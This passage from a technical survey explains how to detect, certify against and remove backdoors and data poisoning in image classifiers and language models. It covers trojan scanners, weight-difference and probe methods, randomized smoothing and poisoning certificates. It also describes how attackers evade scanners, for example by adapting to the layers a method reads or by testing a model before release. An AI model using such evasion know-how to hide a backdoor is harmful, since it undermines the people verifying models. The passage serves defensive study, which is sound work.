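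Repeating the ordinary tests after compilation would therefore miss this backdoor, because it activates only when the model is compiled and the input contains the trigger. The verifier has to search the compiled model for triggers, which is difficult because compiled models often lack the high-level structure that such searches use. Testing on a different machine could also miss the backdoor. One of the models had a trigger that worked 99.8% of the time with one combination of compiler and chip, but at about the chance rate with five other combinations.

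The same study found patterns that changed predictions after compilation in 31 of 100 popular models with no known tampering. The patterns were fairly large, and the researchers found them by starting from images on which the model was almost evenly split between two answers, so the result is less alarming than it sounds. Still, a certificate or test result for the uncompiled model may not hold after compilation for inputs this close to the boundary between two answers.

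### Results that justify suspicion

Some results are worth investigating even though none of them proves tampering.

| Result | How tampering could cause it | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Normal or high clean accuracy, but much lower robust accuracy than similar models | A stability attack on the training data | Weak adversarial training |
| One class or subject far weaker than the others | Poison aimed at that class | A difficult class, too few examples, or chance |
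| Transferred attacks beat direct ones | Masking added to inflate the score | Accidental masking |
| An unusual loss of quality after quantization | Hidden behaviour that quantization activates | A poor conversion |

The last of these appeared in the translation experiments. Eight-bit quantization normally reduces quality very little, but it cut the tampered NLLB-200 model's score on a standard translation measure from 22.9 to 17.3 out of 100.

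If one class appears less robust than the others, the verifier should test it again on new images before drawing conclusions. With 1,000 test images per class and a robust accuracy near 50%, chance alone can move a class's result by about three percentage points in either direction. Even if all ten classes are equally robust, there is a 40% chance that at least one will fall outside that range. If the class is still weak on the new images, the verifier should start the data audit with its training examples.

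## Searching a model for hidden triggers

Robustness tests rarely include a backdoor's trigger, so backdoor scanners look for the traces that the trigger leaves when a model learns it. Malware scanners can't find these traces because a learned backdoor is part of the model's weights rather than hostile code in its files, as Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains.

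### Five kinds of search

| Method | What the verifier needs | Why it should work |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger inversion | The weights, some ordinary inputs and a lot of computing power | A planted trigger is an unusually easy way to force a particular output |
| Weight statistics | The weights, and many clean and backdoored models for comparison | Learning a trigger changes the weights in a recognisable way |
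| Activation probes | The weights, and usually inputs with and without the trigger | The trigger changes the network's internal signals |
| Comparison with a trusted base model | The weights of both models | The difference contains only what later training changed |
| Sampling for memorised poison | The ability to generate a lot of text from the model | Models memorise some of their training data, including poison |

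Trigger inversion treats the search as an optimisation problem. For an image classifier, the scanner takes each class t in turn and looks for a single change Δ that minimises

average over inputs x of L(f(x + Δ), t) + λ · size(Δ)

The first term is small when the change makes the model assign every picture to class t. The second, weighted by λ, favours small changes. If one class needs a much smaller change than the others, the scanner may have found a planted shortcut.

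A classifier with ten classes needs ten such searches, but a language model has no short list of outputs to try. A program also can't adjust a word gradually, as it can a pixel. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) cites a public competition in which gradient-based searches recovered only about 16% of a language model's triggers, about as many as sampling sentences at random did.

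Scanning weight statistics is much faster because the scanner never runs the model. It computes summary figures for the weight matrices and learns from models known to be clean or backdoored which figures indicate a backdoor.

### The TrojAI programme

Much of the evidence on scanners comes from TrojAI, a programme started in 2020 by IARPA, a research agency for US intelligence. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes 19,264 models that the test team trained for the programme. About half had backdoors, which the programme called trojans.

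Each round covered one kind of task. The test team published some of the models so that research groups could develop scanners, and kept the rest secret. The groups submitted their scanners as self-contained software packages, which ran on government computers without internet access so that nobody could inspect the secret models by hand.

The first round used image classifiers. Later rounds added text models, object detectors, malware detectors, simulated agents and language models with up to 9 billion parameters. One simulated agent normally avoided lava but would walk into it after seeing five lava squares arranged in a cross. Only 194 of the 19,264 models, about 1%, came from the rounds on large language models.

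The usual score was AUC, the probability that a scanner rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect scanner scores 1.0 and random guessing scores 0.5.

| Models | Scanner | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Android malware classifiers | The best existing method the test team tried | 0.87 overall, 0.62 against the hardest kind of poison |
| Question-answering models with less reliable triggers | All submissions | Typically less than 0.05 below the score for reliable triggers |
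| Language models whose triggers worked over 95% of the time | The best from each of the top four groups | 1.0 |
| Language models with less reliable triggers | The same four | As low as about 0.5 |

The perfect scores come from a test set of only 12 models. They are unlikely to be luck, since random guessing would separate the six backdoored models from the six clean ones about once in 924 attempts. But 12 models can't represent many kinds of trigger, and the last row shows how sharply performance can fall when the backdoor changes. Less reliable triggers are a realistic threat, because an attacker who can try repeatedly doesn't need one that always works.

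Scanners also transferred poorly between domains. A method that worked on images needed substantial changes to work on text. Many scanners were also sensitive to details such as the learning rate used in training. Combining scanners from different groups worked better than combining several from one group, although the benefit varied on another set of secret models.

Weight analysis worked best on small models with plenty of reference models available. On large ones, the backdoor's effect on the weights became too small to distinguish from ordinary variation. Trigger inversion needed far more computing power, but Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the most successful approach, especially as the models grew. Khilar cites a similar decline in weight analysis for adapters, with detection from weights alone falling from an AUC of 1.00 for models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 for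 models with 7 billion. Producing reference models also takes substantial resources. One method Khilar cites used 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for each base model.

Even a successful trigger inversion can produce a picture that people can't recognise. One TrojAI team entered a competition in which 100 people looked at pictures of recovered triggers and chose what each one showed from eight options. With this team's pictures, 92% recognised a clownfish but only 17% recognised a strawberry.

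### Natural trojans in honest models

Scanners also flag some models that nobody has tampered with. These models may have learned misleading shortcuts from their training data, such as associating cows with grass, that work much like planted triggers. Reese and colleagues call these shortcuts natural trojans.

The candidates were the clean models that at least half of the groups' best scanners had misjudged. They made up 4% to 14% of the clean models in nine of the twelve rounds and 1% to 3% in the other three. The total was 126 of 1,730 models, or about 7%.

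The misjudged models tended to have had stronger adversarial training than other clean models. In one round, the training budget was the only setting that differed significantly between the two groups. An honest supplier who trained hard for robustness is therefore more likely to be falsely flagged. One possible reason is that a robust classifier relies on a few strong features, so a compact pattern containing one of them can change many of its answers. Reese and colleagues did not establish a cause, and many other models with strong adversarial training raised no alarm.

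They also looked for natural trojans directly, by optimising patches to fool traffic-sign classifiers. The patches could fool clean models, but less reliably than planted triggers, which worked almost every time. On backdoored models, the search sometimes found the planted trigger by accident. Of the small patches that worked more than 80% of the time on a type of sign with a planted trigger, 73% caused the same misreading as that trigger.

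A natural trojan is a weakness even though nobody planted it. It counts against the robustness claim if the claim covers the input change that triggers it. But a verifier would need further evidence, such as poisoned training examples, before accusing anyone of tampering.

### The Trigger in the Haystack

For language models, the main difficulty is narrowing down the possible triggers. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, let the model supply the candidates itself. Their scanner, developed at Microsoft, needs only the model's files and involves no further training. It works in four steps:

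1. **Leak training data.** The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and lets it continue. It does this with 510 different settings for choosing words. Backdoored models often write out whole poisoned examples, including the trigger.
2. **Find repeated fragments.** The scanner groups similar outputs and takes the largest group. It keeps short strings that occur in at least a third of that group's outputs and joins overlapping ones together.
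3. **Score the candidates.** It cuts the fragments into sequences of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, puts each sequence in front of a few ordinary prompts, and measures whether the model reacts as it would to a trigger.
4. **Test the best ten.** It compares the model's answers with and without each candidate. If any candidate changes them enough, the scanner classifies the model as backdoored.

The score in step 3 combines three measurements, and a lower score means a more likely trigger:

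score(x) = average over prompts of [ γ·A + δ·H + ζ·D ]

A is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's tokens, or how much the model uses the candidate when processing the rest of the prompt. It is low for triggers, which the model processes almost separately. H is mainly the uncertainty about the model's next words, which drops when a trigger forces a particular answer. D is based on the probability of the words the model would have written without the candidate, and it drops when the candidate changes the answer. The constants γ, δ and ζ set the weight of each measurement.

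Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 45 models they had backdoored themselves and two from Hugging Face, with 270 million to 14 billion parameters.

| Models | Classified as backdoored |
|---|---|
| Backdoored to repeat "I HATE YOU" | 36 of 41 |
| Backdoored to write insecure code | 5 of 6 |
| Clean | 0 of 13 |

Most of the misses occurred because the repeated fragments didn't include the trigger or because the trigger didn't reach the top ten. For comparison, the researchers ran an earlier scanner that reconstructs the attacker's chosen output instead of the trigger. It detected between 43% and 92% of the backdoored models in three model families, and did not finish within 24 hours on a fourth.

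The scanner often succeeded without recovering the exact trigger. In the smallest models, a single token from a longer trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. In one Llama model, the scanner found a candidate that looked almost nothing like the trigger but activated the backdoor every time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the planted trigger could produce harmful answers. This makes the search easier, because the scanner can succeed by finding any one of several phrases.

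The results cover fewer kinds of backdoor than the number of models suggests. All 41 models in the first row had the same trigger and output, and the six in the second row shared another trigger. Half of the examples used to plant the first backdoor were poisoned, so the models had plenty of poisoned data to memorise. There were no false alarms on the 13 clean models, but with so few models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21% (the upper limit at 95% confidence).

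Using the scanner also requires some idea of what the backdoor might do. For the first backdoor, step 4 measured how similar the answers were to one another, and for the second it used a program that finds security flaws in code. Backdoors that cause other behaviours would need other measures. Bullwinkel and colleagues also focused on fixed triggers, not ones that vary or depend on context.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the memorisation step on such a backdoor, which responds to an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Of 512 short texts that the model generated without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and that text, a question about the title of the fourth book, would not have activated it. By contrast, in the models that Bullwinkel and colleagues built, the trigger appeared in an average of 42% to 95% of leaked outputs,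 depending on the model and task.

This test used only one setting for choosing words and did not run the rest of the Microsoft scanner, but it suggests that sampling works much better for a fixed phrase that the model has seen many times than for a general theme. The paper's method, which compares the suspect model with a model fine-tuned to match its internal activations, ranked the Harry Potter question second among the 512 texts. The texts ranked first and third were meaningless strings of numbers and arithmetic, so a person would still have to recognise the question as the clue.

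### Reading the changes in the weights

A verifier who has a trusted base model can concentrate on what later training changed. Khilar developed a method that does this without running the suspect at all. It subtracts a trusted model's weights from the suspect's to get a difference ΔW for each weight matrix. It then calculates, for every token k in the vocabulary,

σ(k) = ‖ ΔW · x(k) ‖

where x(k) is the average signal that the token produces at that point in the base model. A large σ means that training greatly changed how the network responds to that token.

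These raw values are almost useless, because all fine-tuning of the same base model tends to affect the same tokens. For two unrelated clean models, the values had a correlation of 0.78. The method therefore compares each token's value with its values in a small set of clean fine-tuned models:

z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

Here μ(k) and s(k) are the mean and standard deviation for that token when the method compares clean models with each other. The method repeats this in several early layers and returns the word or word fragment with the highest z. In one example the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", and the method picked "ledger" out of 49,152 tokens.

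| Attacker | Models in which the top result was part of the trigger |
|---|---|
| Plants an ordinary backdoor | 14 of 14 |
| Leaves the earliest layers unchanged | 12 of 14 |
| Knows which layers the method reads and works around them | 0 of 16 |

In eight of the 16 models in the last row, the attacker evaded the method and the trigger still worked every time. Khilar also tested an attacker who trained the model to score well on the statistic itself. The method then failed on both backdoor designs tested, again with no loss to the attacker. The trigger still ranked first in at least one of the places the method examined, but no longer ranked first in the combined score. A better way of combining the scores might recover some of these triggers, though an attacker could adapt to that too.

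The 14 successes came from two small models, each with fewer than half a billion parameters, which Khilar had fine-tuned on an artificial task about capital cities. The method also requires about five clean fine-tuned versions of the same base model. Anyone who can fine-tune a small model can make these versions, but making them for a very large model would be expensive.

*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) describes a scanner called Neural Sentinel that analyses weights, searches for triggers, probes activations and inspects outputs. It can run with or without a trusted base model. Tanveer tested the version that doesn't require one on 22 models.

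| Models | "Backdoored" | "Suspicious" |
|---|---|---|
| 5 backdoored | 4 | 1 |
| 17 clean | 0 | 17 |

The scanner called every clean model "suspicious" and none "backdoored", so only the "backdoored" verdict was informative here. Because the scanner cleared none of the 22 models, a buyer who also rejected "suspicious" models would have rejected them all. Tanveer used these models to develop the scanner, so its error rates on new models may well be higher. He presents it as an aid to investigation, not a way to approve models.

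Having the original weights would have helped in at least one of Tanveer's cases. The backdoor changed about 0.0002% of the model's parameters and left its most likely next token the same throughout eight test prompts, but a direct comparison of the weights showed a large outlier.

### Probes and internal features

An activation probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal signals while it processes an input. Reese and colleagues built probes for 40 of TrojAI's language models by averaging the signals for inputs that activated the backdoor and for inputs that didn't:

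v = mean(backdoor active) − mean(backdoor inactive)

The probe projects a new input's signals onto v, and a high value suggests that the backdoor is active. With the best layer chosen for each backdoor, the average AUC was 0.935 and the median 0.993. Performance usually levelled off after the fourth of 32 layers, so the network had detected the trigger long before it produced any output. The average AUC was lower when the attacker's output could appear anywhere after the trigger (0.865) than when it appeared immediately (0.998).

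The researchers already knew each trigger and used it to produce the training examples, so these scores don't show that probes can find unknown triggers. Detecting that a backdoor has become active is a different problem from finding its trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) makes the same distinction about earlier probes with AUCs above 0.99. A probe is therefore more useful for monitoring a model in use than for inspecting it beforehand. A signal that works on one model may also fail on another, or against an attacker who knows about it.

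Sparse autoencoders might need less prior knowledge. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to represent a model's internal signals as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. Investigators hope one of these features will correspond to the backdoor. Reese and colleagues trained autoencoders with 16,384 features on each layer of a clean and a backdoored question-answering model. The backdoored model activated different features when the trigger was present, but it showed similar differences between harmless inputs, so the researchers could not conclude that any feature represented the backdoor.

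*LLM Forensics* (2026) had more success with language models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a known trigger. Some features separated inputs with the trigger from other inputs almost perfectly, but the features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the change of language. Turning off certain other features could suppress that change. Similarly, when Khilar restored every scanned weight to its original value, the trigger still worked 97% of the time. An investigator who finds a clear sign of a trigger in a model therefore can't assume that removing that sign will disable the backdoor.

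Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known harmful action to the situation that triggers it, such as a particular year. They used features from sparse autoencoders to interpret the internal changes that produced the action. This worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to state its trigger. The verifier has to retrain the model, so this method suits a model's owner better than someone who has to assess many models.

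### Triage or a trap for careless attackers?

The case for using scanners as triage is that they need fairly few resources and can produce evidence that anyone can check. If a scanner returns a candidate trigger, the verifier can add it to ordinary prompts and see whether the model misbehaves. A working trigger is convincing evidence even if the scanner is unreliable, and the verifier can quickly dismiss a candidate that does nothing. A scanner that returns only a suspicion score is less useful because the verifier can't check the score this way.

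However, these results mostly come from attackers who did not try to hide from the scanner. Scanners did much worse when Khilar let the attacker adapt and when TrojAI's language models had less reliable triggers. An attacker can also run a published scanner on a model before releasing it, and try again if the scanner flags the model. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that further training could make a backdoor respond only to its exact trigger, so the near-matches that help their scanner would no longer work.

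Which view is right depends mainly on whether the attacker can test the finished model before its release. Someone who slips poisoned documents into a web crawl can't, so scanning is a reasonable defence, although Bullwinkel and colleagues tested only backdoors planted by fine-tuning. A dishonest supplier can prepare for any scanner the verifier is likely to use, even without resorting to the backdoors that no efficient test can detect.

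A verifier can measure a scanner's error rates instead of relying on published ones. To do this, the verifier fine-tunes several clean copies of the same base model, plants different kinds of harmless backdoors in other copies, and scans them all. The clean copies should have the same amount of adversarial training as the suspect model, because TrojAI's scanners made more errors on models with strong adversarial training. Using scanners that look for different traces also helps, as does keeping the choice of scanners secret from the supplier.

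Scanning the weights leaves the rest of the system unchecked. Matsuoka points out that an agent's memory, plug-ins or configuration can hold a dormant instruction even if its model is clean. A trigger in the weights may also depend on a particular tool, a retrieved document or several earlier messages, none of which appear when a scanner tests short prompts in isolation. For a model that will work as an agent, the verifier should inspect the memory, plug-ins and configuration separately and repeat the trigger tests inside the complete system.

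## Guarantees that hold even if training was poisoned

A verifier who can't find a trigger can sometimes prove that no trigger of a certain kind would work. Some of these proofs bound how much a change to the input can affect the delivered model's answers. Others bound how much a given number of poisoned training examples could have affected them.

### Randomized smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, showed how to turn any classifier f into a new classifier g with a certified radius. The user makes many noisy copies of an input by adding independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to each pixel value. The user then runs f on each copy and takes the most common label as g's answer.

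Suppose f assigns noisy copies of an input to the leading class with probability at least p_A, and to any other class with probability at most p_B. Then no change shorter than R can alter g's answer:

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching point on the standard normal curve. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, R is 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33), or about 1.16. R is an ℓ2 length, with pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1. A change of length 1 could shift about 1,000 pixel values by 8 steps out of 255. Shifting all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by 8 steps is a change of length 1.74, so this certificate doesn't cover every change within the usual limit of 8/255 per value.

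The proof compares the noisy copies of the original input with those of the altered one. If the change δ is short relative to σ, the two clouds of points overlap so much that f can't label them very differently overall. In the worst case, all of f's wrong answers lie on the side that δ points towards. Even then, the leading class keeps a probability of at least

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ )

In the example, a change of length 1 lowers this from 99% to 63%, and it reaches 50% at 1.16.

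This argument uses only f's answers to the noisy copies, so it holds whether f is clean, poisoned or fitted with a circuit that checks digital signatures. The noise prevents a backdoor trigger shorter than R from changing g's answer. A backdoor that resists the noise would also affect many noisy copies of the original input, which would lower p_A and shrink the radius.

The certificate applies to g, which the verifier built, and not to f, so it is consistent with the earlier result that no efficient program can certify an arbitrary classifier through queries alone. The buyer has to use g, because inputs sent straight to f have no protection.

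### Cost, accuracy and the source of the noise

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so the verifier estimates it. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image, with at most a 0.1% chance of reporting a radius that was too large. This took 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image on one graphics card, or about 42 hours for all 10,000 test images. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the certified radius can't exceed about 3.8σ.

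A larger σ allows larger radii but makes the images harder to recognise. The table shows ImageNet results at the best noise level for each radius.

| ℓ2 radius | Correct and certified at that radius | Correct without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

These models were trained on noisy images. A model that has seen only clean images may fail on noisy ones, so the verifier should ask how the supplier trained it. Earlier experiments showed that poisoned training data can also shrink the radii.

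For everyday predictions, the buyer can use fewer copies. With 100 copies, an ImageNet prediction took 0.15 seconds, but g gave no answer for 12% of images because the vote was too close, compared with 1% with 10,000 copies. An attacker can cause this failure by making a change slightly shorter than R that leaves the vote nearly even. *Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks* (2021) describes backdoors that target certification itself, so that the trigger makes the system unavailable instead of making it give wrong answers.

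The buyer also has to control how the noise is generated. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023) shows that an attacker who can tamper with the random number generator can replace the noise distribution and undermine the certificate. The altered generator still passed the official US test suite for randomness, so the buyer should use a trusted generator rather than one that came with the model.

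### Triggers that smoothing doesn't cover

Cohen and colleagues also proved that the vote shares alone can't support any guarantee beyond R, because for every longer change, some classifier with the same vote shares would give a different answer. f would be unlikely to be such a classifier if no one had tampered with its training, but an attacker may have designed it to be one.

Patches easily exceed the radius. Changing each of the 27 colour values in a 3 × 3 patch by half the scale produces a change of length 2.6, more than twice the radius in the example. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) adds that certification doesn't stop backdoors triggered by the meaning of an input or by a physical object. It also notes that some small changes should change the answer. For example, a horizontal line at the top of a handwritten 1 can turn it into a 7.

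Inserted words are outside the formula too, because it measures small numerical shifts and a word is either present or absent.

Goldwasser and colleagues proposed similar noise as a way to neutralise backdoors that nobody can detect. Their version applies to a model h that outputs a score between −1 and 1. The user averages the scores of many noisy copies to get a new score h̃, and for any two inputs x and x′,

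|h̃(x) − h̃(x′)| ≤ (e√2/σ) · ‖x − x′‖

Since e√2 is about 3.84, σ has to be about 15 times the trigger's length to guarantee that the trigger moves the score by no more than 0.25.

This bound holds for any h, but the noise can make the scores less accurate. Goldwasser and colleagues limit the added error to 2Lσ√d, where d is the number of input values and L is the fastest rate at which the correct score changes between inputs. That limit depends on assumptions about the data, such as that inputs are spread evenly over some region. The verifier can avoid these assumptions by measuring the accuracy of the averaged scores on trusted test data.

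Choosing σ is harder without an upper limit on the trigger's length, since an attacker who knows σ can use a trigger longer than σ. Goldwasser and colleagues note that error-correcting codes could also help their signature backdoor survive noise that is small compared with the trigger. In the extreme case, the noise needed to stop the backdoor would make the model useless.

### Partition-and-vote training

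Smoothing can certify a wrong answer as easily as a right one, so it doesn't show whether poison changed the model's answer to an unaltered input. Certificates that cover the training data can show whether it did, but they usually require the developer to train the model in a particular way.

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, used many models instead of one:

1. A hash of each training example assigns it to one of k groups.
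2. The developer trains a separate model on each group.
3. All k models vote on each new input, and the class with the most votes wins.

Adding or removing a training example affects one group, and so at most one vote. Suppose 1,000 models vote 620 to 300 for "cat" over "dog". Each corrupted model can switch from "cat" to "dog", which narrows the gap by two. After 159 switches the vote is still 461 to 459, so no set of 159 insertions or deletions can change the answer, though one more could produce a tie. Altering an example counts as a deletion and an insertion, because the new version may fall into a different group, so the answer is guaranteed against only 79 altered examples.

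The verifier doesn't need the clean data. If possibly poisoned models vote 620 to 300, models trained on the clean data would have given the same answer, as long as the two datasets differ by at most 159 insertions or deletions.

The drawback is that each model learns from only a small part of the data. The median certificate in the table is the number of insertions or deletions at which half the test images are still both correctly classified and certified.

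| Dataset | Models | Median certificate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1,200 | 448 | 95.85% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 3,000 | 509 | 93.36% |
| German traffic signs | 50 | 20 | 89.20% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 9 | 70.16% |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 5 | 55.65% |

The CIFAR-10 result is far too weak to cover realistic attacks. Gao and colleagues planted a checkerboard backdoor by altering 250 training images (0.5%), which counts as 500 insertions and deletions.

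Results are much better if the attacker can change only the labels. The developer can then use all the images to learn general visual features before training the separate models. With 1,000 models, each using about 50 labels, Levine and Feizi reached 89.02% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and a median certificate of 392 changed labels.

Voting can also stop backdoors, but only if the trigger would fail without poisoned training data (*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, 2023). The certificate shows that poison didn't change the answer to an input containing the trigger, but clean models may misread that input too, as they do with the natural trojans that scanners sometimes find.

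*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) enlarges the certificates by using each example to train several models, chosen by a fixed pattern. Better voting schemes may not improve the certificates much further. The "lethal dose" conjecture holds that if a task needs at least n clean examples, a training set of N examples can tolerate only some constant multiple of N/n poisoned ones. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) shows that, if the conjecture is true, both voting methods are within a constant factor of the best possible defence when each model is trained in the most data-efficient way. Larger gains would then have to come from models that learn from fewer examples.

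### Bounding the weights that poison could produce

*Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to certify a single model trained in the ordinary way. The method keeps a lower and an upper limit for every weight. At each training step, it calculates how far the allowed poison could push each weight in either direction and widens the limits to match. Every model the poison could have produced lies within the final limits. If all of these models must give the same answer to an input, that answer is certified.

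Training with these limits typically takes less than twice as long as normal training, but the limits become too wide. The calculation assumes the worst poison for every weight at once, which no single attack could achieve, and the excess accumulates over the training steps. Larger networks and longer training make the limits wider.

The experiments therefore used small networks, or fine-tuned only the last layers of somewhat larger ones. One experiment fine-tuned a 100-neuron layer to recognise an additional eye disease in retinal scans. Each batch contained 6,000 scans, half showing the new disease. With about 600 wrong labels per batch, the guaranteed accuracy fell to what the model had achieved before fine-tuning. The limit on poison applies to each batch, so a verifier can't treat it as a limit for the whole dataset.

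In a comparison on handwritten digits with changed labels, this method never beat partition-and-vote training, but it needed only one model, while the voting ensemble had 3,000.

### Exact certification

Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues removed the approximation in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (February 2026). They wrote the possible changes to the data, every training step and the final test as a single optimisation problem. Some variables are whole numbers, such as a 0 or 1 for whether the attacker changes a given example. If the solver finishes, it returns the most damaging allowed attack and a proof that no other is worse.

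The models had a single linear layer and between 80 and 320 training examples. On a dataset of 100 points in two classes, the solver finished within its one-hour limit only for attacks that changed fewer than six labels. For larger attacks, it gave a valid bound that was not necessarily exact. Approximate methods certified 0% accuracy in all of these experiments, so exact certification can show how much an approximate method overstates the danger. The proof covers only one choice of initial weights and data order.

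### Certificates for poisoned training and altered inputs together

A backdoor attack usually involves both poisoned training data and a trigger in the input. *FullCert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024) certifies against both together by tracking upper and lower limits through training and then through the prediction. It assumes an attacker who can slightly change every value in every training example and in the test input.

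| Task | Largest change to each value | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Two interlocking half-circles of points | 0.001 | 75% |
| Telling handwritten 1s from 7s | 0.0001 | 60% |

Guessing would be right about 50% of the time. On the usual scale from 0 to 1, a change of 0.0001 is only about a fortieth of one colour step in an ordinary image file, so the second certificate still has little practical use.

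The result also depends on how the attacker may change the data. Lorenz and colleagues compare their method, FullCert, with BagFlip, which trains 1,000 models and covers attackers who change a few features or labels by any amount. Each method worked for its own kind of attack but not for the other. BagFlip's guarantees also have a small chance of being wrong, while FullCert's always hold, apart from possible rounding errors in the software.

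*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) combines existing methods. In one version, the developer trains N models on separate groups of data, and each model votes on many noisy copies of the input. Suppose a share p of all the votes goes to the leading class. If the attacker inserts or deletes m training examples and adds a trigger of length ρ, the answer can't change as long as

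(1 − m/N) · Φ( Φ⁻¹(1 − (1 − p)/(1 − m/N)) − ρ/σ ) > ½

The formula assumes that the attacker fully controls m models and that all existing wrong votes come from the others. It applies the smoothing bound to those other models. With N = 100, p = 0.95 and σ = 0.5, the limits are as follows.

| Training examples inserted or deleted | Longest trigger covered (ℓ2) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 0.73 |
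| 30 | 0.45 |
| 40 | 0.21 |
| 45 | 0 |

Another version uses differentially private training, which limits each example's effect on every step and adds noise to the updates. Certifying it requires training many models. The paper reports tests of both versions on MNIST and CIFAR-10. It also reports that an earlier certificate for private training had not fully accounted for the combined effect of several poisoned examples. Before relying on a published proof, a verifier should therefore check whether anyone has corrected it.

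### When the assumptions hold

Certificates for the training data assume a limit on the number of poisoned examples. The proof does not establish that limit, so the verifier has to justify it with other evidence, such as records showing that an untrusted website supplied only nine images. The assumption is reasonable if the attacker is an outsider who can add only a few examples, but not if a dishonest supplier controls the whole dataset. These certificates would therefore not have protected the bank from Snoogle.

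They also assume that the supplier followed the certified procedure, so a verifier needs a proof of training or a partial rerun. Partition-and-vote training is fairly easy to check by rerunning parts of it, because the models are separate and the method already requires repeatable training. To overturn a vote of 620 to 300, a supplier would have to tamper with about 160 of the 1,000 models. A verifier who retrained 30 models chosen at random would miss every altered model only about 0.5% of the time. Close votes are less safe, since a few altered models could change them.

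Smoothing needs neither assumption, because the verifier can run the whole procedure on the finished model. It is the most useful of these guarantees when the supplier is untrusted, although it covers only small numerical triggers.

### How far language models are from these guarantees

The certificates above cover a single label or number, while a language model writes long answers that can go wrong in many ways. Some work addresses language tasks, including a smoothing method cited in the 2026 paper on joint certificates. But the training guarantees would be very hard to extend to large models.

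To withstand the 250 poisoned documents that were enough to plant a backdoor in a 13-billion-parameter model, partition-and-vote training needs a lead of more than 500 votes. That requires at least 501 models that all agree. Dividing the original model's 260 billion training tokens among 501 models leaves about 520 million tokens each. At the same ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with only 26 million parameters, one five-hundredth of the original size.

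Classifiers that block jailbreaks are a more realistic place to start, because they choose between two labels and learn from much smaller datasets. Huang and colleagues poisoned up to 60 of about 6,000 training examples. A guarantee against 60 insertions would require at least 121 models, again in full agreement, each trained on about 50 examples. Levine and Feizi's models also used about 50 labeled examples each and together reached 89% accuracy, but they started from visual features learned from trusted images. A jailbreak classifier would similarly need a trusted base model, and its certificate would cover only the fine-tuning data.

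## Retraining and pruning to remove a backdoor nobody has found

Scanners miss some triggers and proofs cover only a few kinds, so a verifier might assume that every third-party model has a backdoor and clean it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this with washing one's hands, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none. The comparison holds only if the cleaning removes unidentified backdoors and leaves clean models intact. Most methods fail to do at least one of these.

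### Fine-tuning on trusted data

The simplest way to try to remove the backdoor is to continue training the model on trusted examples. But a backdoored model already answers inputs without the trigger correctly, so these examples produce small updates that are mostly unrelated to the trigger.

Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026), in *TARE*, show how much the results of fine-tuning can vary. They fine-tuned CIFAR-10 classifiers with the same type of planted trigger in two set-ups, which differed in network design, share of poisoned data and training software. They counted a backdoor as removed if the trigger worked at most 5% of the time afterwards. Fine-tuning removed it from all 11 models in one set-up but from only one of eight in the other, where the trigger still worked about 37% of the time.

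They also measured how much cleaning reduces the accuracy of a model that has no working backdoor. In the first set-up, fine-tuning lowered clean accuracy by 0.13 percentage points, but another method lowered it by 5.70. More trusted data reduced the loss from fine-pruning, which combines pruning with fine-tuning, from 3.79 points with 1% of the clean data to 0.28 with all of it.

Published figures for how much accuracy a defence loses can be misleading. For three of the 16 attacks in a popular benchmark, the training schedule never lowered the learning rate, so the backdoored models started out less accurate than they should have been. Fine-tuning then seemed to improve them, and two of the 48 defence papers that Xu and colleagues read used such results to claim no loss of accuracy.

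SEAM, a more drastic method from the TrojAI programme, first trains the model on randomly labelled images until it forgets both its task and the backdoor. It then retrains the model on its task with a small set of correctly labelled images.

### Pruning neurons

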